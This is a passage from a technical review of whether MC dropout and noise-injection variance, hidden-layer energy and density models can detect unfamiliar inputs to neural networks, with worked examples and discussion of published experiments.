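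They then trained networks with one to ten hidden layers, each 50 units wide, with a dropout rate of 0.05. At 300 points along the line through both clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the Gaussian process by that of the network. Between the clusters this ratio was often around ten, so dropout greatly understated the uncertainty there. At the clusters the ratio was somewhat below one, so dropout somewhat overstated it. Adding layers did not help. They used 500 passes, which gives a sampling error of about 3 per cent in the standard deviation, too small to explain the result.

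The size of the discrepancy depended on the prior. With smaller prior weight variances, dropout was less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data, especially in deeper networks. They also tested whether the arrangement of the clusters mattered by placing two clusters at random in a five-dimensional input space. With three hidden layers, dropout again underestimated the variance between the clusters, or gave a variance at the data as large as the variance between them.

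Good settings of the weights may exist but be hard to reach from the usual random start. To test this explanation, Foong and colleagues started close to a good setting. They first trained a network with two hidden layers for 50,000 steps to reproduce the mean and variance of the reference process, including the rise in variance in the gap. They then moved gradually to the ordinary dropout objective and trained on that alone for another 100,000 steps. The rise disappeared, which suggests that the objective itself is at least partly responsible.

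These experiments use low-dimensional problems with little data because a trustworthy reference exists for them. In a space with many dimensions, a new input rarely lies exactly between training inputs, so the convexity theorem alone has little bearing on photographs. However, the experiments show that two or more hidden layers do not guarantee in-between uncertainty, even where the theory allows it.

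### Choosing data by variance

Foong and colleagues also tested whether the variance could find unfamiliar inputs in active learning, where a model chooses which examples a person should label next. They used the Naval dataset, which has 11,934 examples with 14 features each. Each model started with five labelled examples, and at each of 50 steps it received the label of the unlabelled example with the highest predictive variance. If variance indicates unfamiliarity, this should spread the labels over the dataset and lead to better predictions than choosing examples at random.

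The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data after the last step, averaged over 20 runs. A model that always predicts zero would have an error near 1.

| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random choice | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian process, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random choice | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

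Choosing by variance cut the error to about a third with the Gaussian process, but tripled it with dropout and one hidden layer. In deeper networks it made little difference, except for an improvement of about 10 per cent with three hidden layers.

The inputs form clusters at various distances from the centre of the dataset. The Gaussian process chose examples from every cluster, but the dropout network with one hidden layer missed many of them. The convexity theorem only partly explains this, since dropout did sometimes choose examples near the centre. Dropout failed mainly because its variance stayed high at clusters from which it had already chosen many examples, so it kept choosing more examples there to label.

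The earlier workshop paper examined gaps in standard regression datasets, but used Gaussian weight distributions instead of dropout. For each input feature, Foong and colleagues sorted the examples by that feature, removed the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. On two of the datasets, networks with independent Gaussian weights did about as badly as a network with no weight uncertainty. The linearised Laplace approximation, which has a full covariance matrix and a variance similar to an energy, avoided these failures. The usual random test sets did not reveal the failures because they rarely contain inputs from a gap.

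### A small test with more data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik repeated the comparison on different problems in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (December 2025). Their one-dimensional data came from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 except for a gap between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and added measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or, in one comparison, 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, both with a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled using a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

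The mean predictions of all three methods improved with more data. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network also gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the training data. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Increasing the measurement noise made them wider but hardly changed their shape. Theorem 3 shows that a dropout network with two hidden layers could have had a higher variance in the gap.

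In two dimensions, they trained the models only on points outside a circle and made the target function oscillate rapidly inside it. The Gaussian process had high variance inside the circle. The dropout network, now with 124 units per hidden layer, had large errors there but the same variance as elsewhere. They trained the network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500 so that both would fit the training data about equally well.

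The flat intervals beyond the data may be compatible with the sine-curve experiment of Postels and colleagues, even though the dropout variance in that experiment grew outside the training range. Far from the data, the activations of ReLU units typically grow in proportion to the distance, and the dropout variance grows with the square of the activations. Postels and colleagues trained on inputs from 0 to 20, while the inputs in the newer experiment all lay within 1.3 of zero, perhaps too close to the training data for this growth to show. In a gap between clusters, no comparable effect makes the variance grow.

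Such small tests can't settle how dropout behaves in general. Djupskås and colleagues judged the shapes of the variance curves by eye and reported no measure of how closely they matched. The Bayesian network had tanh units while the dropout network had ReLU units, so dropout was not the only difference between them. The dropout networks also fit poorly, with a mean squared error that averaged 0.384 over 100 random starts on data scaled to a variance of 1. Djupskås and colleagues call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method. In the version published in January 2026, they changed the abstract to say that the dropout estimates may not be as reliable as Bayesian ones, rather than that they are not.

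Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) state the result more strongly in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*. They cite these experiments as confirming that dropout tends to give uniform uncertainty across the input space, and as evidence that variational Bayesian networks become more uncertain outside the training data. But the Bayesian network in the experiments did not use variational inference. The variational networks in Xu and colleagues' own work have independent Gaussian weights, and Foong and colleagues found that such weights miss in-between uncertainty much as dropout does.

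Djupskås and colleagues got a better variance from dropout networks by training the same network from several random starts and pooling all the passes. The variance then rose in the gap and at the edges, much as it did for the Bayesian methods. By the law of total variance, the pooled variance is the average dropout variance within each network plus the variance of the mean predictions across networks. The first part was flat, so the improvement came from the second, because separately trained networks make similar predictions near the data and different ones where there is none. Pooling networks without any dropout came even closer to the Bayesian shape. Pooling requires several training runs instead of one, and the information about familiarity comes from differences between the trained weights, with little added by the injected noise.

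## Why would training make the variance low on familiar inputs?

The bounds in the previous sections depend on a density model of the activations, but a more common argument for treating variance as a sign of unfamiliarity does not need one. According to Postels and colleagues, noise-based uncertainty estimates rest on the idea that a network trained with noise learns to compensate for that noise only on its training data, so high variance after training indicates an unfamiliar input. The loss function does push variance down on the training data, but nothing in it keeps variance high on other inputs.

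### The variance inside the loss

Take a training input x with target y, and let f̄(x) be the mean output over the noise. The error on one pass is (y − f̄) + (f̄ − f). Squaring this gives a cross term that averages to zero, because y − f̄ is fixed and f̄ − f has mean zero. The expected loss is therefore

𝔼[(y − f(x, ε))²] = (y − f̄(x))² + Var[f(x, ε)].

With p = 0.5, the small example network outputs 10, 4, 6 or 0, with a mean of 5. If the target is 7, the squared errors are 9, 9, 1 and 49. Their average is 17, which is the squared error of the mean prediction (4) plus the variance of the outputs (13).

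This identity is exact for any noise and any network depth. Summing it over the training set shows that training with squared loss and injected noise minimises the error of the mean prediction plus the variance, both taken only at the training inputs.

Researchers first used this kind of result to explain why noise reduces overfitting. In 1995, Bishop analyzed noise added to the data, and Camuto and colleagues later extended the analysis to Gaussian noise in every layer. They write the expected loss as the noise-free loss plus a penalty and a remainder. If the loss is half the squared error, the penalty is half the gradient approximation to the predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs. In untrained six-layer networks, the penalty was larger than the remainder for every starting point and noise level they tried. Networks trained with the penalty instead of noise had similar test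 losses to those trained with noise.

Training a classifier does little to reduce the variance at inputs it already classifies with confidence, which include many of the most familiar ones. With two classes and small noise, the penalty at each training input is about ½q(1 − q) times the variance of the score, where q is the probability the classifier gives to one of the classes. The factor q(1 − q) falls from 0.25 when q is 0.5 to 0.007 when q is 0.993.

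### Away from the training inputs

The loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs, so the variance elsewhere depends on how the network extends its fit. Our own calculations for a few small examples show that this variance can be either high or low.

Suppose the training inputs fill the intervals [−4, −2] and [2, 4], and training adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input. If the target is −1 in the left interval and 1 in the right one, a flexible network can keep the loss near zero by being flat over each interval and rising by 2 across the gap. If it rises steadily, its slope in the gap is ½ and the standard deviation of its output there is 0.05, compared with almost zero at the data. Postels and colleagues describe this pattern. But if the target is 1 in both intervals, a constant function fits perfectly and has no variance anywhere. The training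 inputs are the same in both cases, so the difference in variance in the gap comes from the targets.

Even when variance depends on the input, training does not necessarily make it follow the density. For example, suppose a linear unit has two independent features with mean squares of 4 and 0.04 in training, and the target is their sum. Training with dropout at p = 0.1 gives both features a weight of 0.9, because the loss from a wrong weight and the loss from variance are both proportional to the feature's mean square. The dropout variance is then 0.36 at both (2, 0) and (0, 2), even though the density is much lower at (0, 2), where the energy is 50 rather than 0.5.

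Additive noise on the same features is worse in one respect, because the trained network responds least to changes in the direction where they would be most unusual. With σ = 0.5, the trained weights are 0.94 for the first feature and 0.14 for the second. The second feature hardly varies in training, so the network loses little accuracy by giving it a small weight.

Shrinking the weights also lowers the variance at inputs that aren't in the training data. Halving the weights of a linear output unit divides its dropout variance by four at every input. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights used in most training, also tends to shrink the weights.

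### Far from the training data

Far enough from the data, a network's behavior depends mostly on its activation function. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear in each. Along a ray from the origin, its units eventually stop switching on or off, and from then on every activation changes at a constant rate with the distance t.

Under additive noise of fixed size, the gradients are then constant and so is the variance. Dropout multiplies the activations, which grow in proportion to t. Each dropout result gives the output its own slope along the ray, so for large t

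V ≈ t² · Var[slope].

The small network's dropout variance is 13 at (1, 2) and 1,300 at (10, 20). With additive noise of σ = 0.5 on the inputs and hidden units, the variance is 6.04 at (1, 2) and 6.56 at (10, 20), and it does not increase for inputs further out.

Dropout variance grows with distance only if some active units affect the output. Along the ray through (−1, −2), both hidden units of the small network are off, so its dropout variance is zero at any distance. Large networks usually have some active units in every direction, so their dropout variance typically grows.

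Gal and Ghahramani compared activation functions on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, then made predictions beyond the period of the data. The uncertainty kept increasing with distance from the data when the networks used ReLU, but stayed bounded when they used tanh. For tanh, they had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible. Tanh activations never exceed 1 in absolute value, which limits the variance that dropout can produce.

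In a ReLU network, the energy of the hidden activations also grows with the square of the distance, so dropout variance and energy agree in this region. But an untrained network behaves the same way, and the growth depends on distance from the origin rather than from the training data. Many inputs can't go far from the origin because pixel values have a fixed range. Moving an input toward the origin makes the variance misleading. In a ReLU network without bias terms, darkening a photograph to a tenth of its brightness divides the dropout variance by 100, however unfamiliar the photograph is.

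### The Bayesian reading

Gal and Ghahramani argue that the random networks produced by dropout are approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior. If the approximation is good, the networks' predictions should vary little where the training data constrain them and more elsewhere, as in Bayesian linear regression.

The argument uses variational inference, which picks a family of simple distributions over the weights and looks for the member closest to the posterior. One measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

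−𝔼[log p(Y | X, ω)] + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)),

where ω is the set of weights, q is the simple distribution and p(ω) is the prior. Gal and Ghahramani choose a family in which each unit's outgoing weights are either all at their trained values or all zero, as under dropout. One random pass for each training example then gives an estimate of the first term, which is the usual training error up to scaling. The second term becomes approximately weight decay. Ordinary training with dropout and weight decay therefore minimises an approximate version of this objective.

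The second term is what could keep variance high away from the data. If the weights have independent Gaussian distributions with learned variances sⱼ², it contains −½ log sⱼ² for each weight, which becomes very large as the variance goes to zero. In linear regression with independent features, noise precision β and prior precision α, the best compromise is

sⱼ² = 1/(β Σᵢ xᵢⱼ² + α).

A weight that the data determine well therefore gets a small variance, and one that the data don't constrain keeps its prior variance. In the earlier example of two features with mean squares 4 and 0.04, with 100 examples and α = β = 1, the variance is 0.01 at (2, 0) and 0.8 at (0, 2), while dropout gave 0.36 at both.

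Dropout with a fixed rate does not have this effect. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, shows that for linear regression the second term consists of weight decay, an entropy that depends only on the dropout rate, and a constant. When the rate is fixed, training can change only the weight decay term, which lowers the variance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, extend the Bayesian interpretation to Gaussian noise on the weights. They leave the noise on at test time and either fix its size or learn it. Their training loss includes the prediction error and weight decay, but not the logarithm of the noise variance. They recognise that without that term, learned noise may shrink until the network is almost deterministic, and suggest subtracting λ times the sum of the squared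 noise levels from the loss when needed.

In a linear unit, this correction cannot produce a useful noise level. The prediction error also depends on the square of each noise level, so the two terms combine into a single multiple of that square. The best noise level is then zero if the multiple is positive and infinite if it is negative. The logarithm in the variational objective avoids both outcomes.

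The experiments behind these two readings mostly used familiar inputs. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, using test examples drawn at random from the same datasets. Dropout gave the test data the highest average likelihood on all ten. In another experiment, they rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps. For the images in the middle, which the network classified as a 5, the scores for different classes spread widely and overlapped. Those images were unfamiliar, but they were also near the boundary between classes, so the experiment can't show which caused the spread.

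Yuan and colleagues tested their method on a noisy sine curve within the range of the training inputs. Its intervals were narrower than dropout's and covered more of the points. When they added increasing noise to a photograph of a ship, the outputs became more dispersed. This is the desired result, but the test used only one photograph and one kind of change.

### Is the posterior a real one?

When dropout is used to approximate the posterior, each weight has only two possible values, its rescaled trained value and zero. A Gaussian prior gives any two values probability zero, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between dropout's distribution and the prior is infinite. *Deep Insights* avoids this by replacing each value with a very narrow Gaussian, but its bound on the probability of the data then falls without limit as the Gaussians become narrower. Training can ignore the part of the bound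 thatHS falls without limit, because that part does not depend on the trained weights. However, the objective then no longer measures how close dropout is to the posterior.

The problem with multiplicative Gaussian noise is different. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* justifies this noise with a prior proportional to 1/|w|, whose integral is infinite near w = 0. If the likelihood is positive at zero, as it is in regression with Gaussian observation noise, the prior times the likelihood also has an infinite integral, so there is no proper posterior for the noise to approximate.

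*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* argues that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating inference in the original one. On problems with an exact solution, dropout's predictive posterior gives the true model zero probability. This can happen even with a single weight. If its mean is 2 and p = 0.1, the weight is zero in a tenth of the passes and 2.22 in the rest, so it never equals a true weight of 2. The paper also attributes the multiple peaks in dropout's predictive distribution to the method's design, since the true posterior need not have them.

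*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) also explains dropout in Bayesian terms, but it interprets the multiplicative noise as part of the prior on the weights, not as a posterior. On that reading, the noise reflects an assumption made before seeing the data, so its spread alone does not measure the uncertainty that remains afterward.

These objections remove the general guarantee that the Bayesian interpretation seemed to offer. The variance could still help detect unfamiliar inputs, since even a poor approximation to a posterior could rank inputs well.

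### Variance and the amount of data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout variance at a fixed rate does not. For a single weight of 2, an input of 1 and p = 0.1, it is

(0.1/0.9) · 2² · 1² = 0.44,

whether the weight comes from 10 examples or 10,000. Bayesian linear regression with prior and noise variances of 1, and training inputs all equal to 1, gives a variance of 1/(N + 1). This falls from about 0.1 to 0.0001.

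Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a general version in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Duplicating every example in a dataset does not change the average training loss, so the same weights still minimise the sum of that loss and any fixed penalty, and the distribution of dropout outputs stays the same. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real datasets rarely consist of copies, but it holds for any architecture and any loss.

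The problem gets slightly worse if the penalty weakens in proportion to 1/N, as weight decay does in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, instead of staying fixed. For one weight and an average outcome of 2, the formulas in *Deep Insights* give a trained weight of 1.64 with 10 examples and 1.80 with 10,000, and the dropout variance rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

Dropout variance can also rank inputs wrongly. This matters for detecting unfamiliar inputs because detection depends only on the ranking, so a variance that was merely too large everywhere would be harmless. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 examples at (1, 0) and 10 at (0, 1), and both weights are 2. The dropout variance is 0.44 at each point, while the Bayesian variance is about 900 times higher at the rare point. This helps explain why, in the previous section's active-learning experiment, dropout kept selecting examples from clusters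 that already had many labels.

Osband and colleagues propose a different source of disagreement. They train several networks and add to each one a random network that stays fixed during training. Each trained network learns to cancel its random network at the training inputs. Nothing forces this cancellation where there are no data, so the sums can differ there. If they also add noise to the targets, the procedure produces exact posterior samples in linear regression with Gaussian noise. The training loss still acts only at the training inputs, but the random networks provide the variation elsewhere that dropout lacks.

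### Learning the dropout rate

The data-size objection is usually answered by learning the dropout rate. *Concrete Dropout* does this because epistemic uncertainty should decrease with more data. Once the rate can change, the entropy term in the variational objective pushes it toward 0.5, while the penalty on variance at the training inputs pushes it toward zero. The variance penalty grows with the number of examples and the entropy term doesn't, so more data should lower the rate. *Deep Insights* proves that the best rate in linear regression goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity.

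But the dropout rate can fall much too quickly. In the example with one weight and an average outcome of 2, the formulas give a best rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ after ten examples. This makes the variance 4 × 10⁻⁸, but the correct value is 0.09. Dropping the weight would mean predicting 0 for ten outcomes that average 2, and the probability of such a mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, N, whereas the correct variance shrinks only as 1/N. In a wide network, losing one unit usually matters less, and the entropy matters more because it grows with the number of units. Consistent with this, *Deep Insights* reports that the rate moves towards 0.5 in larger models.

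The dropout rate that scores best on the objective also isn't always a good one. *Deep Insights* compared several rates in a network with four hidden layers. When it assumed little measurement noise, the rates that scored well on the objective also gave the test data a high likelihood. When it assumed more noise, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout, even though it gave the test data a lower likelihood. With a thousand times more data, the two measures agreed again.

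Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation as data accumulate, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference. Also, if all units in a layer share one rate, changing that rate doesn't change the ratios between a linear output's variances at different inputs. In the case with 10,000 examples at one point and 10 at the other, a shared rate would still give both points the same variance if the weights stayed equal.

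### Smaller noise

Noise can serve as a test of sensitivity without the Bayesian account. If small disturbances inside a network change its answer a lot, the answer is fragile. Small Gaussian noise suits this test better than dropout because it keeps the network close to its normal operation, where the gradient approximation is accurate. Dropout removes whole activations and can move the network into a state unlike any noise-free one.

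However, small noise also creates little pressure during training to suppress its effect, because the penalty on variance is proportional to σ². Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the penalty 2,500 times weaker. If the noise is added only after training, there is no penalty, so low variance on familiar inputs must come from some other feature of training, such as examples that already contain natural noise.

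A recent method lets the network learn how much noise to add. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026), in *Gaussian Neural Networks*, give each hidden unit a usual activation μ and a variance σ² that depends on the input. For an activation a, they add a multiple of

½[(μ − a)²/σ² + log σ²]

to the training loss. For a given a, this is lowest when σ² equals (μ − a)², so the noise should be large when the activation is unusual. They therefore expect inputs far from the training data to have high predictive variance.

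This loss contains a term that stops the noise from shrinking to zero at unusual activations, but the loss acts only on training inputs. In the simpler of the two designs, σ² is a smooth function of the unit's own activation that either only rises or only falls as the activation increases. If it rises, an unusually high activation receives more noise and an unusually low one receives less, whereas a Gaussian energy centred at μ would increase in both directions from μ. The other design computes σ² from the whole preceding layer and can represent more complex patterns. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß describe their results on uncertainty as mixed, and they see no reason to expect the predicted spread to be well calibrated without further adjustment.

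## Does high energy in a hidden layer mean that an input is unfamiliar?

Even if predictive variance followed energy exactly, it could detect unfamiliar inputs only if their energies differed from those of familiar ones. The false alarm rate is easy to control. Setting the threshold at the energy that 1 per cent of familiar inputs exceed gives a familiar input a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, however badly the density model fits. Most alarms may still be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the threshold catches 90 per cent of these, 100,000 inputs produce 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Ensuring that unfamiliar inputs exceed the threshold is harder, because their energies may be ordinary or even unusually low.

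### When low energy is unusual

A Gaussian energy centred at zero is lowest where every activation is zero, but in many dimensions almost no training inputs lie near that point. Suppose a layer has 512 independent activations, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The energy is half the sum of their squares. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the energy has mean 256 and standard deviation ½√(512 · 2) = 16. About 95 per cent of training inputs have energies between 224 and 288. An input at the centre has energy 0, which is 16 standard deviations below the average, even though the density there is e²⁵⁶, or about 10¹¹¹, times higher than at a typical input.

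This is because there is so little space near the centre. A ball with half the typical radius has 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) times less volume than one with the full radius, and the higher density near the centre offsets only a factor of 10¹¹¹. An input is typical if it lies in the region that contains nearly all the probability, and the point of highest density can be far outside that region. In a ReLU network without bias terms, an all-zero image reaches this point because it has zero energy in every layer.

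Park and Blei allow for this when they use energy to detect unfamiliar inputs. They score an input by (E(h) − μ)², where μ is the average energy of familiar inputs that they kept out of training. The score is therefore high if the energy is far from the average in either direction. They expect the energy to be approximately normally distributed in a very wide network, and a normal distribution has two tails. (One formula in their paper omits the factor ½ from the energy. This would double the mean and the standard deviation to 512 and 32 but would not change the ranking of inputs.)

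This score conflicts with their density uncertainty criterion, which makes variance proportional to energy. An input with an energy of 200 is unusual under the two-sided score, because its energy is 3.5 standard deviations below the average. But under the criterion its variance is 22 per cent lower than a typical input's, so a user who looks for high variance would count it among the most familiar inputs.

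One could also look for unusually low variance, but estimates from repeated passes may be too imprecise. A standard deviation of 16 is only about 6 per cent of the average energy, and estimating a variance that precisely takes about 500 passes. Calculating the energy directly takes much less computation.

Low energies are less informative if familiar inputs vary widely in energy. The average is always half the number of activations if Σ matches the training data, but the standard deviation of 16 depends on the activations being independent and Gaussian. Suppose that each image also has its own contrast, a factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 that multiplies all its activations. After refitting Σ, the average energy is still 256, but the standard deviation is about 139, so an energy of 200 is unremarkable.

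Li and colleagues also object that typicality depends on the quantity measured. In 512 dimensions, the length of a Gaussian vector is nearly always close to √512, or 22.6, and the average of its entries is nearly always close to zero. The centre has an unusual length but an ordinary average. The point (1, 1, …, 1) has exactly the typical length, and its energy is 256, but its average of 1 is 22.6 standard deviations from zero. Park and Blei's two-sided score gives this point the lowest possible value, even though it is as unusual as the centre.

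### Density models that prefer the wrong images

The same problem occurs with real images and much more flexible density models. A normalising flow is a neural network built from invertible steps, so we can compute exactly the density it assigns to an image. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) reviews findings by Nalisnick and colleagues and by Kirichenko and colleagues that such models can assign higher densities to images from another dataset than to images like those they were trained on. In the best-known case, a flow trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 assigns higher densities to pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

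House numbers are simpler pictures, and their pixel values vary less around a similar average. In the Gaussian example, if unfamiliar inputs have the same centre as familiar ones but only 0.8 times the spread in each of the 512 directions, their energies average 164, with a standard deviation of 10. Nearly all of them have lower energies than nearly all familiar inputs. A detector that flags inputs with high energy therefore has an AUROC close to 0, while the two-sided score has an AUROC close to 1.

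Elflein reviews other proposed corrections, including methods that compare two densities to remove the influence of the background, adjust for the complexity of an image, or combine several density models. More flexible models alone do not seem to be enough. Elflein tested energy-based models, in which a neural network with few restrictions computes the energy, and found that on most datasets they did not inherently detect unfamiliar inputs better than other density models.

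A model that fits the training data better can even be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues started with the Gaussian model used in the Mahalanobis method, fitted to activations in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then moved the Gaussian's covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the activations spread. The model's fit to familiar images got steadily worse, but it became steadily better at detecting photographs from other classes.

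They explain this with a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and variance 1. A Gaussian centred at 0 fits the familiar inputs perfectly, and its energy has an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the centre far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92. The energy then increases from left to right, which gives the best possible ranking because inputs further to the right are more likely to be unfamiliar. Someone who knew only the familiar inputs could not know which way to move the centre.

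### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee detection, because changing the coordinates that describe the inputs changes their densities but not their probabilities. Suppose that a positive feature x has density e⁻ˣ. The density is 0.99 at x = 0.01 and 0.37 at x = 1, so the smaller value seems more familiar. Using log x as the coordinate instead multiplies the density by x. The density is then 0.0099 at x = 0.01 and still 0.37 at x = 1, so the smaller value seems much less familiar. With the coordinate 1 − e⁻ˣ, the density is 1 everywhere, so all values seem equally familiar.

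An input's Gaussian energy stays the same when the activations are rescaled or mixed by an invertible matrix A, provided the covariance is refitted from Σ to AΣAᵀ. But the layers of a network also apply nonlinear functions, which can change the energies, so different layers can rank inputs differently.

Training determines these coordinates, which may be an advantage. Li and colleagues argue that a density model used to detect unfamiliar inputs should ignore differences that don't matter to the user. In their example, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed. A model of individual breeds then gives every dog 4.6 more energy than every cat, a difference that doesn't help detect other kinds of animal. A hidden layer that learned only to distinguish dogs from cats would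 not have this problem, but it might miss what distinguishes a fox from both.

### Weakly excited features

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, unfamiliar images should activate the learned features weakly. Dietterich and Guyer review two earlier experiments in which the vector of activations in the last hidden layer was shorter for images from classes absent from training. In their own network, training moved the six known classes away from the centre into separate clusters, while most images from the four unseen classes remained near the centre.

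They also tested whether the missing activation came from the object in the picture or from its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, dogs and trains, and kept seven others, such as cats and buses, as unseen classes. They copied images of the known classes and heavily blurred only the object in each copy. If blurring changed a feature's activation, the feature must have been responding at least partly to the object. They then compared each unseen image with the average image of the class it most resembled, and calculated how much each type of feature lowered the unseen image's score for that class.

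The image with the lowest top score lost 6.2 points through features that normally respond to the object and raise the class score. The other three types of object feature together accounted for only 1.3 points. Across all 857 unseen images, features of the first type produced almost all the variation in the score. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, at least for detectors based on class scores. The blurring left each object's outline intact, so the test may have missed features that respond only to outlines.

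Weak activations are misleading when the energy is centred at zero, because multiplying every activation by 0.8 multiplies both the energy and the dropout variance of a linear output by 0.64.

An energy centred on the known classes can detect unfamiliar inputs that an energy centred at zero misses. Suppose that a layer has two activations and that training images come from two equally common classes, centred at (6, 0) and (0, 6), with each activation varying independently with variance 1. An unfamiliar image weakly activates both features, which gives (2, 2). The energy centred at zero is ‖h‖²/38, which averages 1 for training images but is 0.21 for this image, placing it among the most familiar inputs. Half the squared distance to the nearest class centre, as in the Mahalanobis method, also averages 1 for training images but is 10 for this image, which correctly marks it as unusual. Park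 and Blei's two-sided score would also help, since 0.21 is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

Shorter activation vectors don't always have lower energy, because energy also depends on direction. In the earlier example of two features with correlation 0.9, the point (0.8, 0) is closer to the origin than (1, 1) but has about three times the energy. An image with only some of the familiar features can therefore have high energy, while one that activates all of them weakly has low energy.

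### Feature collapse

In the cases so far, unfamiliar inputs still produce different activations from familiar ones, so a better density model or a two-sided score could detect the difference. With feature collapse, the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same activations as familiar ones. Two inputs with identical activations in a layer have identical energies in that layer and all later ones, and the same output variance if noise is added only from that layer onwards.

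Classifiers can collapse features because training only requires them to separate the training classes. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. It had not needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, and when they showed it dogs, the activations overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to mistake new categories for similar familiar ones with high confidence.

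Li and colleagues estimated how much information is missing in larger networks by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of familiar and unfamiliar images. They gave it examples of both, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network, trained on an internet-scale collection of images, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score on unseen ImageNet-like classes. They treat this shortfall as unavoidable for any method based on these activations. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that an energy score detects. For example, if unfamiliar activations have the same centre as familiar ones but 0.8 times the spread, a linear classifier does no better than chance, while the two-sided energy score separates them almost perfectly.

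One way to prevent collapse is to require the network to preserve distances. A function h is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants a and b such that, for all inputs x and x′,

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit prevents collapse by keeping the activations of distant inputs some distance apart. The upper limit stops a tiny change in a familiar input from moving its activations far. An ordinary Lipschitz condition has only the upper limit, so it allows collapse, and a network that maps every input to zero satisfies it.

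Skip connections make it possible to guarantee both limits. Suppose that a layer computes h(x) = x + g(x), and that g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1. The skip connection alone keeps the two inputs at their original distance. The function g can increase or decrease that distance by at most a fraction c, so

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Jeremiah Liu and colleagues relies on this property. It limits c through spectral normalisation, which rescales a weight matrix when its spectral norm exceeds a chosen value. Its output layer approximates a Gaussian process whose variance increases as the activations move away from those of the training inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues' deep deterministic uncertainty also combines skip connections with spectral normalisation. After training, it fits a Gaussian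 to the activations of each class and uses the density of this mixture to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the network may shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it 58 times. Setting the limit on c at 1 or more gives the network more freedom, but the proof then provides no positive lower limit. A continuous function must also map some different inputs to the same point when its output has fewer dimensions than its input, as in a network that reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image to 512 activations. For such a network, the lower limit can hold at most on a restricted set of inputs, such as realistic photographs.

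Preserving pixel distances between images may also conflict with the purpose of the network. Moving a picture of a cat slightly to one side can change most of its pixels, but a good classifier should still respond in nearly the same way. The bi-Lipschitz condition keeps information in the activations, but it doesn't ensure that unfamiliar inputs get high energy, because the density model may fit the activations poorly. A single Gaussian, for example, can give low energy to activations in a gap between clusters.

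In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) tried another way of keeping more information, by adding a second training task in which a decoder had to reconstruct the input from a hidden layer. Giving this task more weight made the density of the hidden activations better at detecting images from another dataset, and small weights achieved this with no noticeable loss of accuracy. But when they slightly rotated familiar images or added noise to them, different weights produced the same accuracy and very different AUROCs. The experiment therefore gave no way to choose the weight that best described the network's actual uncertainty.

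### The choice of layer

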